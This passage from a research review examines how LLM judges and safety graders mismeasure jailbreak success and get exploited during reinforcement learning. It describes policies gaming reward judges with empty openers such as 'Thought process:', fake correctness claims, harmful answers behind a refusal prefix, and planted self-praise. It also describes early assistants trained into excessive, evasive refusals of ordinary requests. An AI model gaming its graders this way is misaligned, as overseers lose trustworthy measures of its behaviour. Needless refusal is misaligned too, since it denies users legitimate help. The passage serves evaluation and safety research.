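The judges did use new information when their judgments weren't already fixed. Explaining recent slang and events in 194 English prompts raised the average F1 score, which penalizes both missed harm and false alarms, by 0.06. Alloula and colleagues found no consistent link between a judge's accuracy and how readily it adopted a new definition.

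A developer who adds a rule such as "a refusal at the start does not make the answer safe" should therefore check that the judge follows it. Some judges do, as GPT-4o-mini did when Zhou and colleagues reworded the rubric.

### Answers that sound harmful but are of no use

Graders can also overstate how well an attack worked. An attack may get a model to agree eagerly to a harmful request and then give vague, wrong or irrelevant instructions. A grader that only searches for refusal phrases counts this answer as a success. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024) introduced a grader that measures how useful an answer would be to an attacker. It checks whether the model refused and separately assesses how specific and convincing the answer is.

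The researchers used 17 attacks to collect four models' answers to 60 forbidden prompts. Five people labelled each answer, and the researchers compared the median label with the scores from StrongREJECT and seven other graders. More recently, *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) compared six graders with human labels on two datasets. StrongREJECT did well on both, behind only JADES, which breaks a harmful request into smaller criteria and scores each one. All the graders except the HarmBench classifier used the same underlying language model, so the differences among those five came from how they used it.

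Yet in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, people agreed with the fine-tuned StrongREJECT grader on only 22% of the answers it flagged as harmful. The grader's version and the attacks may both matter. The Best-of-N attack tried each request up to 10,000 times. A grader that wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000 will almost certainly report at least one success in 10,000 attempts, even if the model refuses every time.

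The researchers corrected for this by multiplying each attack success rate by the grader's precision, the share of flagged answers that people also considered harmful. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest success rate before the correction and the lowest after it. They advise collecting several flagged answers for each request instead of stopping at the first.

Even the corrected rates may overstate how often the models gave usable harmful answers. The labellers rated whether the model complied, not whether its instructions would work, so malicious code that could not run still counted as harmful. The paper also cites work by Panfilov and colleagues (2025) on models that fool safety classifiers with deceptive answers that sound harmful.

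Empty answers can make a safety gain look larger than it is. If training replaces them with plain refusals, the attack success rate falls, but an attacker loses nothing useful.

### Correcting the measured rate

If people have labelled enough answers to estimate a grader's sensitivity and specificity, a developer can correct for both kinds of error:

true rate = (measured rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

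This correction rearranges the relation that Chouldechova and colleagues give between the true and reported rates. Rogan and Gladen published it in 1978 to estimate how common a condition is from the results of an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to LLM judges and adds a confidence interval that accounts for uncertainty in both the measured rate and the human-labelled sample.

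They show that the formula still works if the new answers contain more or less harm than the labelled ones, as long as the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. Training against a grader can break that condition, for example if the model learns to put refusals in front of harmful answers.

In the earlier example of 1,000 answers, which uses the flip count from Zhou and colleagues' experiment, 300 answers stay harmful while the flagged rate falls from 29.1% to 23.5%. The grader flags no harmless answers, so its specificity is 1 and the formula reduces to the measured rate divided by the sensitivity.

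| Answers measured | Measured rate | Sensitivity used | Corrected rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Before the change | 29.1% | 97% (291 of 300) | 30.0% |
| After, with the old sensitivity | 23.5% | 97% | 24.2% |
| After, with the new sensitivity | 23.5% | 78.3% (235 of 300) | 30.0% |

Using the old sensitivity, the developer would report a drop from 30% to 24.2% and could truthfully say it had corrected the figures with human labels. It would see that nothing improved only by using the new sensitivity. Developers therefore need to collect new human labels after training, on answers from the trained model.

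Those labels must include answers that the grader passed, because the 65 harmful answers it missed are among those 765. If people checked only the 235 flagged answers, they would find all of them harmful. The grader's precision would be 100%, and multiplying by it would leave the rate at 23.5%.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that correcting a judge's verdicts with the same error rates for every model can make a comparison less accurate. Fiedler used two judges to compare Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on questions with known answers. In biology, Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 percentage points higher than Qwen's. The raw verdicts of one judge, Mistral Large, put Gemma 12.7 points below Qwen. A correction that used one set of error rates for both models put Gemma 33 points below, with a confidence interval that excluded zero.

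The judge was much worse at grading Gemma's answers than Qwen's. The formula divides by sensitivity + specificity − 1, which was about 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen. Dividing by a number as small as 0.09 magnifies any error in the estimates. Using separate error rates for each model removed the false confidence, but the resulting interval, −64 to +53 points, was too wide to be useful.

Another method, PPI++, did better. It takes the share of answers that people labelled correct in a sample from the model being tested, then adjusts that share using the judge's verdicts on a larger set. It correctly put Gemma ahead, though by about 15 points. These tests measured factual accuracy, but a model before and after safety training can differ in the same way as two separate models.

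A measured rate of zero is hard to interpret when the grader has low sensitivity. *Catching One in Five* (2026) studied a judge that reviewed agents handling transactions. The judge caught roughly a fifth of the known kinds of defect and flagged nothing in one set. The formula would leave a measured rate of zero at zero, but the paper concludes that such a result cannot set an upper limit on the true rate without independent human data. The same caution applies to an attack success rate near zero after training if nobody has checked whether the grader can still detect the model's harmful answers.

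### Small samples and uncertain labels

Estimating sensitivity requires harmful answers, which may be scarce. In the example above, labelling 100 random answers after the change would yield about 30 harmful ones. Even if the sample matched the true rates exactly, a rough 95% interval for the sensitivity would run from 64% to 93%, and the corrected rate could be from 25% to 37%. With 400 labels, the range for the corrected rate would shrink to about 27% to 33%.

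The correction can produce impossible rates when the labelled sample is very small. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) applied it to film recommendations but estimated specificity from only three labelled examples, and three of the four corrected rates fell below zero.

Sometimes it is better to use the human labels directly. Lee, Zeng and colleagues tested seven judges on votes from Chatbot Arena, and none was accurate enough to make a corrected estimate more precise than one from the same number of human labels alone. On AlpacaEval, GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough.

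The formula also treats human labels as correct. Suppose 100 of 2,000 answers are harmful and people label each answer correctly 95% of the time. They will label 95 of the harmful answers and 95 harmless ones as harmful. A perfect grader would flag only half of those 190 answers, so its sensitivity would appear to be 50%. The correction would then raise the grader's harmful rate from the true 5% to the labellers' mistaken 9.5%.

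Taking the median of five labels, as the StrongREJECT researchers did, reduces careless errors but cannot settle a disagreement about what counts as harm. One request in *Who Judges the Judges?* asks for a translation of a French sentence that calls smoking one of life's pleasures and says that discussing its dangers only creates panic. The benchmark labels a faithful translation unsafe because it repeats a harmful message without a warning. The guard YuFeng-XGuard labeled it safe, and many readers might agree. That label counts as an error on the benchmark, but it would be correct under a policy that allowed accurate translation.

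People did not label every answer in that benchmark either. Three language models supplied the first verdicts, and a fourth reviewed the cases where they disagreed. Experts inspected 20% of the unanimous cases and between 40% and 80% of the others, so a mistake shared by all three models could easily remain. The final labels include 465 disputed answers, which the researchers left out of the guards' error rates. Of these, 365 came from requests involving encoded text, so the published rates omit some of the hardest cases.

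The labelling procedure can introduce its own bias. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, the labelling form showed the judge's verdict, which the paper acknowledges may have biased the labellers towards it. Rating scales can also let surface features affect the score. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, full compliance scores 5, but an answer that largely complies and adds a disclaimer scores 4. Both count as harmful in the study's yes-or-no labels. If a developer averaged the ratings instead, a model could lower its human-rated harm by adding a disclaimer to the same instructions.

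## Training runs that show which grader weaknesses a model learns

Researchers can find grader weaknesses by editing answers, but a weakness affects training only if the model learns to exploit it, so only training runs can show which weaknesses matter in practice. Most runs so far use mathematics problems, because a simple program can check the final answer and show when the grader is wrong.

### Near-empty answers marked as correct

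Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, found one such weakness when a training run collapsed. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, compared each of the policy's answers with a reference solution and replied yes or no. The policy's answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens, and its KL divergence from the starting model rose sharply. The policy had stopped solving the problems and wrote only openers such as "Solution" or "Thought process:", which the judge consistently marked as correct.

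The researchers then gave a range of judges ten strings that contain no answer. The table shows how often some of the judges accepted four of these strings on questions from many subjects.

| Judge | Blank space | Colon | "Thought process:" | "Let's solve this problem step by step." |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 3 70B | 76.8% | 77.2% | 73.0% | 59.8% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 49.7% | 49.2% | 67.0% | 70.5% |
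| Qwen2.5-7B | 9.8% | 15.7% | 11.7% | 15.4% |
| GPT-4o | 9.4% | 4.7% | 28.9% | 23.8% |
| o1 | 0.3% | 0.4% | 3.4% | 2.2% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.0% | 1.0% | 0.5% | 4.1% |

The judges were given the correct answer, so they only had to compare the string with it. Larger size didn't prevent these errors, since Qwen2.5-72B accepted far more of these strings than Qwen2.5-7B. The rates also depend on the questions. On a second set, o1 accepted "Thought process:" 10.8% of the time.

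Like a flip rate, these percentages show what a judge would accept if a policy wrote it. The collapsed run is stronger evidence because the policy started writing the openers without anyone planting them. But it is a single run with one judge, and Zhao and colleagues contrast it with one that did not collapse.

### A more accurate judge that policies exploited

*From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compared judges both on fixed answers and in training. In the paper's system, rules first check whether the policy's answer matches the reference. Such rules often reject correct answers in unfamiliar formats, so a small language model rechecks every answer they reject.

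The researchers fine-tuned one of these models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, to make it a better judge. On fixed answers that the rules had rejected, the original model recovered 49% of the correct ones, and the fine-tuned version recovered 62%. It was also right more often when it accepted an answer (73% versus 68%).

The order reversed in training, where a 7-billion-parameter policy averaged 57.3% on six mathematics benchmarks with the original judge, 55.6% with the fine-tuned one, and 55.0% with the rules alone. Huang and colleagues detected exploitation only in the run with the fine-tuned judge. They could see it because GPT-4o also graded the answers as a reference, without supplying any reward.

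The original model also had weaknesses. It accepted many meaningless strings when the researchers tested it directly, but the policy did not exploit them. So neither a judge's accuracy nor a list of the strings it accepts was enough to predict what would happen in training.

### Exposure

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, suggest that the missing factor is how often the policy produces each pattern. Training can reinforce a pattern only when the policy writes it and the judge accepts it. They therefore multiply the two rates to get the pattern's exposure. Multiplying again by the number of answers in a training step gives the expected number of rewarded fakes per step:

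exposure per step = answers per step × share of answers with the pattern × share of those that the judge wrongly accepts.

One of their runs used 256 answers per step. Before training, 2.13% of the policy's answers only claimed that its "advanced algorithms" had shown the answer to be correct, without giving one. The judge accepted this claim on 61% of problems. The exposure was therefore 256 × 0.0213 × 0.61, or about 3.3 rewarded fakes per step.

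The policy also wrote a second pattern, which announces a proof but never gives one. The judge accepted it on 90% of problems, so it would look like the greater danger in a test of the judge alone. But the policy wrote it much less often, and its exposure was only 1.4. The table compares this run with another that used the same judge, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct. In the second run, the rival pattern was a fake system message.

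| Run | Pattern | Policy writes it | Judge accepts it | Exposure per step | Outcome |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| A | Claim about algorithms | 2.13% | 61% | 3.3 | Exploited from step 60 |
| A | Announced proof | 0.59% | 90% | 1.4 | Not exploited |
| B | Announced proof | 1.40% | 90% | 3.2 | Exploited from step 60 |
| B | Fake system message | 1.87% | 30% | 1.4 | Not exploited |

In run A, the policy exploited the pattern that the judge accepted less often, and in run B it exploited the pattern that it had initially written less often. Exposure correctly identified the exploited pattern in both runs.

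### Thirty-six runs with planted patterns

Lyu and colleagues studied 14 patterns, 13 from Huang and colleagues and one from Zhao and colleagues. The patterns include a lone "{", random characters, the word "True" and "Thought process:". Before training, only 19 of 174,760 answers sampled from the model they trained, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, matched a pattern. Even a judge that accepted all 19 would have rewarded only about 0.03 such answers per training step.

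The researchers therefore planted the patterns by first fine-tuning the policy on 2,000 of its own correct answers, with some replaced by the 14 strings. They made three starting policies this way, and each string made up 0.3% of the examples for one policy, 1.2% for another and 4.0% for the third. They chose these frequencies without regard to what the judges accepted, so any link between a pattern's frequency and its later exploitation would be evidence of a causal effect.

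They then measured both parts of exposure. They found the judges' error rates by having each of seven judges grade every string on 471 problems. They found how often the policy wrote each string by sampling 4,000 answers from each starting policy on each set of problems. They recorded the exposures before training began.

The researchers trained the policy with GRPO for 300 steps, using the judge's verdict as the only reward and no KL penalty. A rule-based checker compared the final answers with the correct ones. Every ten steps, the researchers tested the policy on 100 separate problems, twice each. They counted a pattern as exploited if its share of wrong but accepted answers had risen by at least 5 percentage points in two consecutive tests.

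The 36 main runs consist of 21 seeded runs on hard problems, 12 seeded runs on easy ones, and three runs without planted patterns. The policy exploited a pattern in 12 of the 21 seeded runs on hard problems and in none of the other main runs. Lyu and colleagues also ran six smaller tests with only two planted patterns, which together made up 3% to 3.8% of the fine-tuning examples. Runs A and B above are two of these tests. The table shows how often each measure correctly identified the first exploited pattern.

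| Measure taken before training | Main runs with exploitation | Runs with two planted patterns |
|---|---:|---:|
| Exposure | 12 of 12 | 6 of 6 |
| How often the judge accepts the pattern | 6 of 12 | 2 of 6 |
| How often the policy writes the pattern | 2 of 12 | 4 of 6 |

In five of the 12 main runs, the winning pattern was neither the one the judge accepted most often nor the one the policy wrote most often. Exposure also helped predict when exploitation began. Doubling exposure roughly halved the number of steps before it began. For run A, the researchers had predicted step 82, with a 90% range of 44 to 153, and exploitation began at step 60. In all six smaller runs, exploitation began somewhat earlier than the central prediction but within the range.

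Exposure had a smaller advantage at predicting whether a policy would exploit a pattern. Its AUROC was 0.974 in the 24 runs with the four main judges, compared with 0.937 for the judge's error rate alone. Many of these cases are easy to predict, because a policy cannot benefit from a string that the judge never accepts. A developer who can test only the judge will still learn which patterns to rule out, but not which of the remaining ones the policy will exploit first.

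The results may also explain Huang and colleagues' puzzle. Lyu and colleagues trained policies against the same two judges. The fine-tuned judge accepted a lone "{" on 63% of problems and "Thought process:" on 61%, while the original accepted them on 13% and 37%. All three policies trained on hard problems exploited the fine-tuned judge, but only one exploited the original. The fine-tuned judge was still more accurate on the policy's ordinary answers (97.9% versus 93.3%), because those answers rarely include such strings.

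The evidence from the 36 runs is narrow. The main seeded runs all began from one of three starting policies, so runs with the same starting policy are not independent. The policies were small, the problems all had whole-number answers, and the researchers looked only for patterns they already knew. About a quarter of the fine-tuning examples in the main runs contained planted strings. The effect of the dose of planted strings was in the expected direction but just missed statistical significance (p = 0.056).

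The three runs without planted patterns showed no exploitation within 300 steps. Policies in Zhao and colleagues' and Huang and colleagues' experiments did reach such patterns by themselves, but those experiments used different policies and training problems. An opener such as "Solution" may also be easier to reach than a lone bracket, because it can begin a normal answer and the policy only has to stop there. No experiment has tested this explanation.

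### Hard problems and later takeovers

Exposure counts rewarded answers, but the same reward can have a larger or smaller effect on the policy depending on the rest of the group. In a GRPO group of eight answers, of which the judge accepts a share q, each accepted answer receives an advantage of

√(7(1 − q) / 8q).

Each accepted answer gets an advantage of 1.62 if the judge accepts two of the eight, but only 0.72 if it accepts five. Early in training, the vulnerable judges accepted about a fifth of the answers to hard problems and almost two-thirds of the answers to easy ones, so an accepted fake received about 2.6 times as much advantage on a hard problem as on an easy one.

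Training reinforces a pattern on average only if the judge accepts it more often than the policy's other answers, because rejected fakes count against it. A claim that the judge accepts 61% of the time may do no better than an honest attempt on an easy problem, but it easily beats honest attempts on a hard problem where the judge accepts 20% of them.

Lyu and colleagues compared 12 pairs of training runs that differed only in the set of problems. In seven pairs, the policy exploited a pattern only on the hard problems. In no pair did it exploit a pattern only on the easy ones. The lowest exposure of any exploited pattern in the main runs was 1.9, yet some patterns on the easy problems had exposures as high as 9.4 and did not spread. The two sets also drew on different sources, so difficulty may not explain the whole difference.

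A policy may drop the weakness it exploited first for one that works more often. In one run with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the judge, the policy began to exploit "{" at step 40 and "Thought process:" at step 50, and by step 300 "Thought process:" had replaced "{". The judge accepted "{" on 69% of problems and "Thought process:" on 86%. Once most answers in a group are "{", the group's average reward approaches the success rate of "{", so the policy can gain only from answers the judge accepts more often.

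Six of the 46 runs had a later takeover of this kind or at least a second exploited pattern, and in all six the judge accepted the later pattern more often than the earlier one. A takeover requires that the policy still be writing the pattern the judge accepts more often. In run A, the policy had stopped writing the announced proof, which would have succeeded more often than the claim about algorithms. Exposure measured before training therefore predicts the first pattern a policy exploits but not the last. Blocking one pattern by rule did not prevent exploitation, because the policy exploited whichever suitable pattern was left.

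### Adding a known bias to a clean judge

The strings in these experiments replace the answer, whereas safety artifacts more often accompany an answer that still has content. Training with an LLM judge and a rubric is closer to this second case. Wang and colleagues ran reward-hacking experiments in an environment they call CHERRL, using planted biases to separate quality from bias.

CHERRL uses two judges, both based on Qwen3.5-27B. A clean judge scores the answer against a rubric from 0 to 1. The other only checks whether the answer has a chosen feature, such as praise for itself, and returns 1 or 0. The reward is

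reward = clean score + 0.5 × feature found.

The researchers train the policy, Qwen3-4B, on the combined reward but can track its two parts separately. The clean score only approximates quality, but when two of the researchers graded a sample of answers, their grades differed from it by an average of 0.095.

The researchers use two measures to date the start of exploitation. The first is the average gap between the reward and the clean score. Because the feature adds 0.5 to the reward, a gap of 0.10 means that about a fifth of the answers contain it. The second is how common the feature is among the answers with the highest rewards. Exploitation begins at the first step where both measures exceed their thresholds. The researchers tried 12 combinations of thresholds and chose the step that came up most often.

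They tested four kinds of feature on two tasks, following instructions and answering health questions. The table lists the six settings where exploitation occurred. The odds ratio shows how the feature was associated with answer quality during the first 60 steps. A value above 1 means the feature was more common in good answers, and below 1 means it was more common in poor ones.

| Task | Rewarded feature | Exploitation begins at step | Odds ratio |
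|---|---|---:|---:|
| Health | Polite or reassuring closing | 68 | 1.02 |
| Health | Closing with "feel free" | 91 | 0.91 |
| Instructions | Words such as "empower" | 116 | 1.09 |
| Instructions | Fixed three-part format | 301 | 0.86 |
| Health | Self-praise | 460 | 0.57 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 478 | 0.53 |

Within each task, models exploited features with a higher odds ratio sooner. Wang and colleagues explain that when a feature is more common in good answers, the clean score already rewards those answers, so the feature becomes more frequent as training reinforces them. When a feature is more common in poor answers, the clean score works against it. For example, if 20% of good answers and 32% of poor ones contained self-praise, the odds ratio would be 0.53, and the clean score would push self-praise down while the bonus pushed it up.

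Only two of the six ratios are above 1, and only slightly, so the results give better evidence that a conflict with good work delays exploitation than that a close link speeds it up. There are also only six settings, and the ratios are imprecise. For example, the ratio for the three-part format is 0.86 over the first 60 steps but 1.01 over the first 30.

Raising the bonus from 0.3 to 1.0 also moved the start from step 133 to step 70 for "feel free" and from step 316 to step 262 for the format.

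The policy did not exploit the bias during the run in the other two settings, which rewarded a polite closing in the instruction task and a fixed format in the health task. The researchers think the policy seldom wrote such text in those tasks and might have needed far more steps to find the bonus. That would fit the idea of exposure, but they did not test this with a longer run.

Once exploitation had begun, features that were harder for the model to write spread more slowly. When the researchers simply asked Qwen3-4B for each feature, it produced the fixed format 66% of the time and each of the others at least 95% of the time. The fixed format spread much more slowly than the others, whatever the size of the bonus.

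The bonuses harmed the model to different degrees. On HealthBench, the original model scored 42.8, and training with the clean score alone raised this to 47.4. Training with an added bonus for "feel free" gave 44.4, and a bonus for polite closings gave 43.2, so the model lost most of the possible improvement but still scored above the original. With a bonus for self-praise, the score fell to 36.1.

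### Judge ability and plausible wrong answers

A policy can also exploit a judge without using any special phrase. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained two small Qwen2.5 policies on school mathematics problems. The eight judges, which had 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, saw the problem and the solution but not the correct answer. Wang did not plant any patterns or add a bonus.

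Most of the accepted wrong answers were fluent solutions with an ordinary mistake. In one, the policy had to add up the number of pictures three people drew. It correctly found 5, 8 and 28, then gave the sum as 31 instead of 41, and the strongest judge accepted it. In a sample of 220 accepted answers, 127 set up the problem incorrectly and 54 had arithmetic errors.

The table shows results for the policy with 0.5 billion parameters. The judge's ability is its AUROC for telling correct answers from wrong ones, measured before training. The error rates after training are averages over steps 101 to 150.

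| Judge | Ability | Wrong answers accepted before | Wrong answers accepted after | Policy's accuracy before | Policy's accuracy at step 150 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.885 | 16% | 47% | 33% | 33% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.844 | 27% | 86% | 33% | 25% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.842 | 28% | 76% | 33% | 30% |
| OLMo-2 7B | 0.829 | 27% | 89% | 33% | 21% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.762 | 45% | 91% | 33% | 11% |
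| OLMo-2 1B | 0.759 | 43% | 99% | 33% | 2% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.740 | 45% | 99% | 33% | 9% |

Better judges limited the damage, but even the best one came to accept almost half of the wrong answers, and the policy's accuracy did not improve. Across the 12 combinations of policy and judge, the rank correlation between the judge's ability and the depth of exploitation was −0.69, with a 95% interval from −0.94 to −0.14. Depth of exploitation is the rise in the error rate as a share of the distance from its starting value to 100%.

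The correlation is based on only twelve combinations, with two to four runs each. These combinations share judges and policies, so the true uncertainty is probably greater than the interval indicates. Size alone predicted error rates poorly across model families, since judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters ended up with error rates between 47% and 89%.

Some researchers have argued that the gap between the judge's ability and the policy's determines how soon exploitation begins. Wang tested this with two comparisons chosen in advance, and both counted against the gap as the main cause. In one, the 0.5-billion policy was trained against the 3-billion Qwen judge, and the 1.5-billion policy against the 7-billion one. The first pair had the larger gap, but exploitation reached the halfway mark after about 26 steps, compared with about 90 for the second pair. With so few combinations, however,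 Wang could not statistically separate the gap's effect from that of the judge's ability.

Flat accuracy could also mean that the training method was too weak to teach anything. To check, Wang trained both policies with the correct answer as the reward. The larger policy gained 5.4 percentage points, so its flat accuracy under a judge was due to the judge. The smaller one showed no clear gain, so its failure to improve under a judge may be due to the training method. Its decline under the weaker judges is still evidence against those judges, because rewarding correct answers caused no such decline.

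Some of these runs would have looked successful in the training logs. The accuracy of answers sampled during training rose early in 11 of the 12 combinations. In the four rising cases that Wang checked, the policy had mainly become less random, so its samples more often matched the answer that was already most probable. When the policy always gave its most probable answer, its accuracy hardly changed.

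This study seems to conflict with the evidence that an accurate judge can be easy to exploit, probably because the policies exploited different weaknesses. Wang's policies produced plausible mistakes, and a test on ordinary answers measures how well a judge detects those. Such a test barely measures how a judge scores a lone bracket or an empty claim of correctness, because ordinary answers rarely look like that. Wang also used only judges without special training, whereas the accurate judge in Huang and colleagues' experiment had been fine-tuned for the task.

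### What carries over to safety graders

None of these runs graded safety, and the phrases that influence safety graders differ from a lone bracket in that nobody would have to plant them. Models with safety training already write "I'm sorry, I can't help with that" whenever they refuse.

A refusal on its own is usually the right answer to a harmful request, though, so the relevant exposure is to the whole pattern of a refusal phrase followed by usable harmful content. This pattern may be rare even in a model that apologises constantly. In Feng and colleagues' experiment, the guard model WildGuard missed about 33% of unmodified harmful answers, and adding an opening refusal made it miss another 38%, so it would accept roughly 70% of answers with this pattern. With 256 answers per step, about 1.1% would need to have the pattern to produce 1.9 rewarded answers per step, the lowest exposure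 that led to exploitation in Lyu and colleagues' main runs. The 1.9 figure comes from one mathematics experiment and is not a safety threshold, but it shows that a fairly uncommon pattern could be enough for exploitation.

A policy is less likely to exploit the grader on harmful requests than on hard mathematics problems, because it can easily earn the reward honestly by refusing. If a policy already refuses most harmful requests and the grader accepts 90% of its answers, a disguised harmful answer that the grader accepts 70% of the time scores below average, and GRPO will discourage it. A grader could therefore fail badly on edited answers and still do little harm in training.

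This protection can disappear when a second reward favours helpfulness, as in the earlier phrase-list example. Some policies have learned during safety training to refuse and then comply. Requests that the policy rarely refuses at the start of training carry a similar risk, because training has fewer refusals to reinforce.

A policy can add disclaimers and warm closings to any answer, including a refusal. The nearest tested case is CHERRL's polite closings, which the policy exploited within 100 steps in the health task. They were easy to write and did not conflict with good answers in that task, and the same is probably true of many safety phrases. If a grader favours such a phrase, the policy's score could rise quickly without any change in how often it refuses.

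Wang's fluent mistakes point to a risk that a search for suspicious phrases would miss. Safety graders also work without a reference answer, and some overlook whole kinds of harmful content even when it is undisguised. A policy could learn to produce more of this content without adopting any recognisable wording. Detecting the change would require people, or a grader that does not share the weakness, to check the content itself.

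## Training on harmlessness graders: real gains and hidden harm

The most visible problem in early attempts to train models against a harmlessness grader was excessive caution. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) describe chatbots at the AI company Anthropic that kept giving the same exaggerated responses to sensitive questions, such as recommending therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure.

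The researchers blamed their data, in which crowdworkers had tried to provoke the model and, at each turn, picked the more harmful of two answers. The reward model learned from these choices which answers to mark down, but the data contained few thoughtful replies to harmful requests. A policy could probably get a very good score just by recognising harmful requests and writing something like "I can't answer that". During training, the policy's harmlessness score reached the upper end of the range in the human data, while its helpfulness score stayed within the usual range. Training on a larger share of ordinary requests partly solved the problem.

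Such refusals are harmless, so the reward model scored their harmlessness correctly. Whether they deserve a top score depends on what the graders are told to value. In *Constitutional AI*, a later Anthropic paper, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) acknowledged that crowdworkers had rewarded evasiveness, and set out to train an assistant that would explain its objections instead. A language model compared pairs of answers using about ten written principles, and its choices replaced the human harmlessness labels. The crowdworkers who evaluated the results had instructions to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless answers. The researchers say this instruction explains why the earlier model, trained for both helpfulness and harmlessness, did not outscore one trained only for helpfulness by a wider margin.

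### Grading refusals by explicit rules

OpenAI researchers tried to specify good refusals more precisely. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, define the ideal response to most harmful requests as a brief apology and a statement that the model can't help, without judgmental language. A grader model estimates the probability that each of about 20 simple statements is true of an answer, such as "contains a short apology". The reward is then

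total reward = helpfulness score + sum of (weight × probability) over all the statements.

The researchers fitted the weights so that ideal refusals rank above clumsy ones and answers with disallowed content rank last. An apology raises the score by design, but an answer that apologizes and then gives harmful instructions should still rank last if the grader detects the instructions.

For comparison, the researchers trained a model on human safety ratings. Its first version got a "perfect" safety score but refused every harmless prompt in the test. Only a third of the rated sets for harmless prompts included a badly rated refusal, so the reward model was trained on three times as many good refusals as bad ones. These safety ratings made up just 1% of the reward model's training data. The researchers added refusals from a list of about 50 as bad examples and trained the model again. In a blind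 human evaluation, the corrected model gave no unsafe answers but still refused 15% of harmless prompts. The model trained with rules refused 3%, and 97.3% of its answers contained nothing unsafe.

Three automated graders also measured the gain from the rules on 790 unsafe prompts from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations.

| Grader | Safe answers, helpfulness training only | Safe answers, with rules | Gain (points) |
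|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Grader used in the reward | 69.3% | 96.0% | 26.7 |
| OpenAI's moderation model | 73.7% | 95.9% | 22.2 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 85.7% | 95.2% | 9.5 |

The gain measured with the grader that had supplied the reward was almost three times the gain measured with Llama Guard 2. The two graders' scores differ mainly for the model without rules and are nearly the same for the trained model. If the policy had learned to fool its own grader, Llama Guard 2 should have rated the trained model's answers as less safe than that grader did, unless it had the same weakness.

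Mu and colleagues also trained policies with weaker graders. On a human-labelled test set, the graders' accuracy ranged from 44% for the smallest to 94% for the largest. As measured by the large grader, policies trained with the smaller graders stayed about as safe but refused more harmless requests.

### Rewarding the words of a refusal

The effect is clearer when the reward depends only on wording. *Towards Context-Invariant Safety Alignment for Large Language Models* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a stress test that gave full reward to any open-ended answer containing a refusal phrase such as "I am sorry". A policy trained with GRPO soon earned almost the maximum reward but scored badly with a stricter judge. The policy was also trained on multiple-choice versions of the same requests, which a program graded accurately, but it still used the shortcut on open-ended prompts.

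With a language model as judge, the gain was more substantial but narrow. The policy passed 97% of safety tests that resembled its training prompts and 73% of those that the researchers had built differently. It passed every version of only 14% of the underlying requests in the unfamiliar set. A high score on familiar prompts can therefore reflect a real improvement that doesn't extend to new wording.

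### The share and the amount of missed harm

Few developers would use a bare phrase list as a reward today. Lee and colleagues tested more realistic graders by training two policies, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with GRPO for 300 steps. Each step used eight answers to each of 32 prompts. Harmful prompts made up 40% of the training set, and the rest were borderline prompts and ordinary instructions, which the policies lost reward for refusing.

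Most runs used Jev, the commercial judge that returns a probability of harm. The researchers call a harmful answer a confident miss if Jev gives it less than a 7% chance of being harmful. They chose this threshold because Jev's confident verdicts were at least 95% accurate on 100 human-labelled answers. In a larger test before training, Jev confidently passed 30 of 267 harmful answers and never confidently flagged a harmless one, so all its confident mistakes were ones that a policy could exploit.

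Two reference graders, Qwen3Guard and OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, labelled the policies' answers without affecting the reward. The researchers used these labels to calculate two figures:

share = confident misses / all harmful answers

amount = confident misses / all answers to harmful prompts

The share of harmful answers that a judge misses can rise while the number it misses falls. By Qwen3Guard's labels, about 1,030 of every 10,000 answers were harmful in the first 50 steps of one Llama run, and Jev confidently passed 148 of them. In steps 150 to 299, about 300 per 10,000 were harmful, and Jev confidently passed 54. The number of confident misses fell by almost two-thirds, while their share of harmful answers rose from 14% to 18%. On its own, the higher share could suggest that the policy was learning to evade the judge, but it rose because training reduced the harm that Jev could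 detect faster than the harm it missed.

The table shows how the amount, as measured by Qwen3Guard, changed between the same two periods in the Llama runs. The last column gives the attack success rate on HarmBench after training, which was 28.7% before. The researchers trained with each reward twice, using different random seeds.

| Reward for answers to harmful prompts | Confident misses, first run | Confident misses, second run | HarmBench attack success |
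|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Jev's probability | 1.48% → 0.54% | 1.74% → 1.30% | 4.0%, 15.3% |
| Jev's probability, plus a reward for helpfulness on other prompts | 1.25% → 0.47% | 1.43% → 0.47% | 1.7%, 3.3% |
| Jev's probability turned into yes or no | 2.41% → 3.93% | 2.00% → 3.74% | 16.3%, 16.7% |
| Jev's probability, or GPT-4o-mini's verdict if Jev is unsure | 1.58% → 2.59% | 1.65% → 2.27% | 2.3%, 9.7% |
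| GPT-4o-mini's verdict | 1.67% → 2.71% | 2.17% → 2.60% | 6.0%, 7.7% |
| WildGuard's probability | 0.27% → 0.21% | 0.16% → 0.21% | 4.0%, 6.3% |

In the last row, the misses are WildGuard's, with a stricter threshold of 1%.

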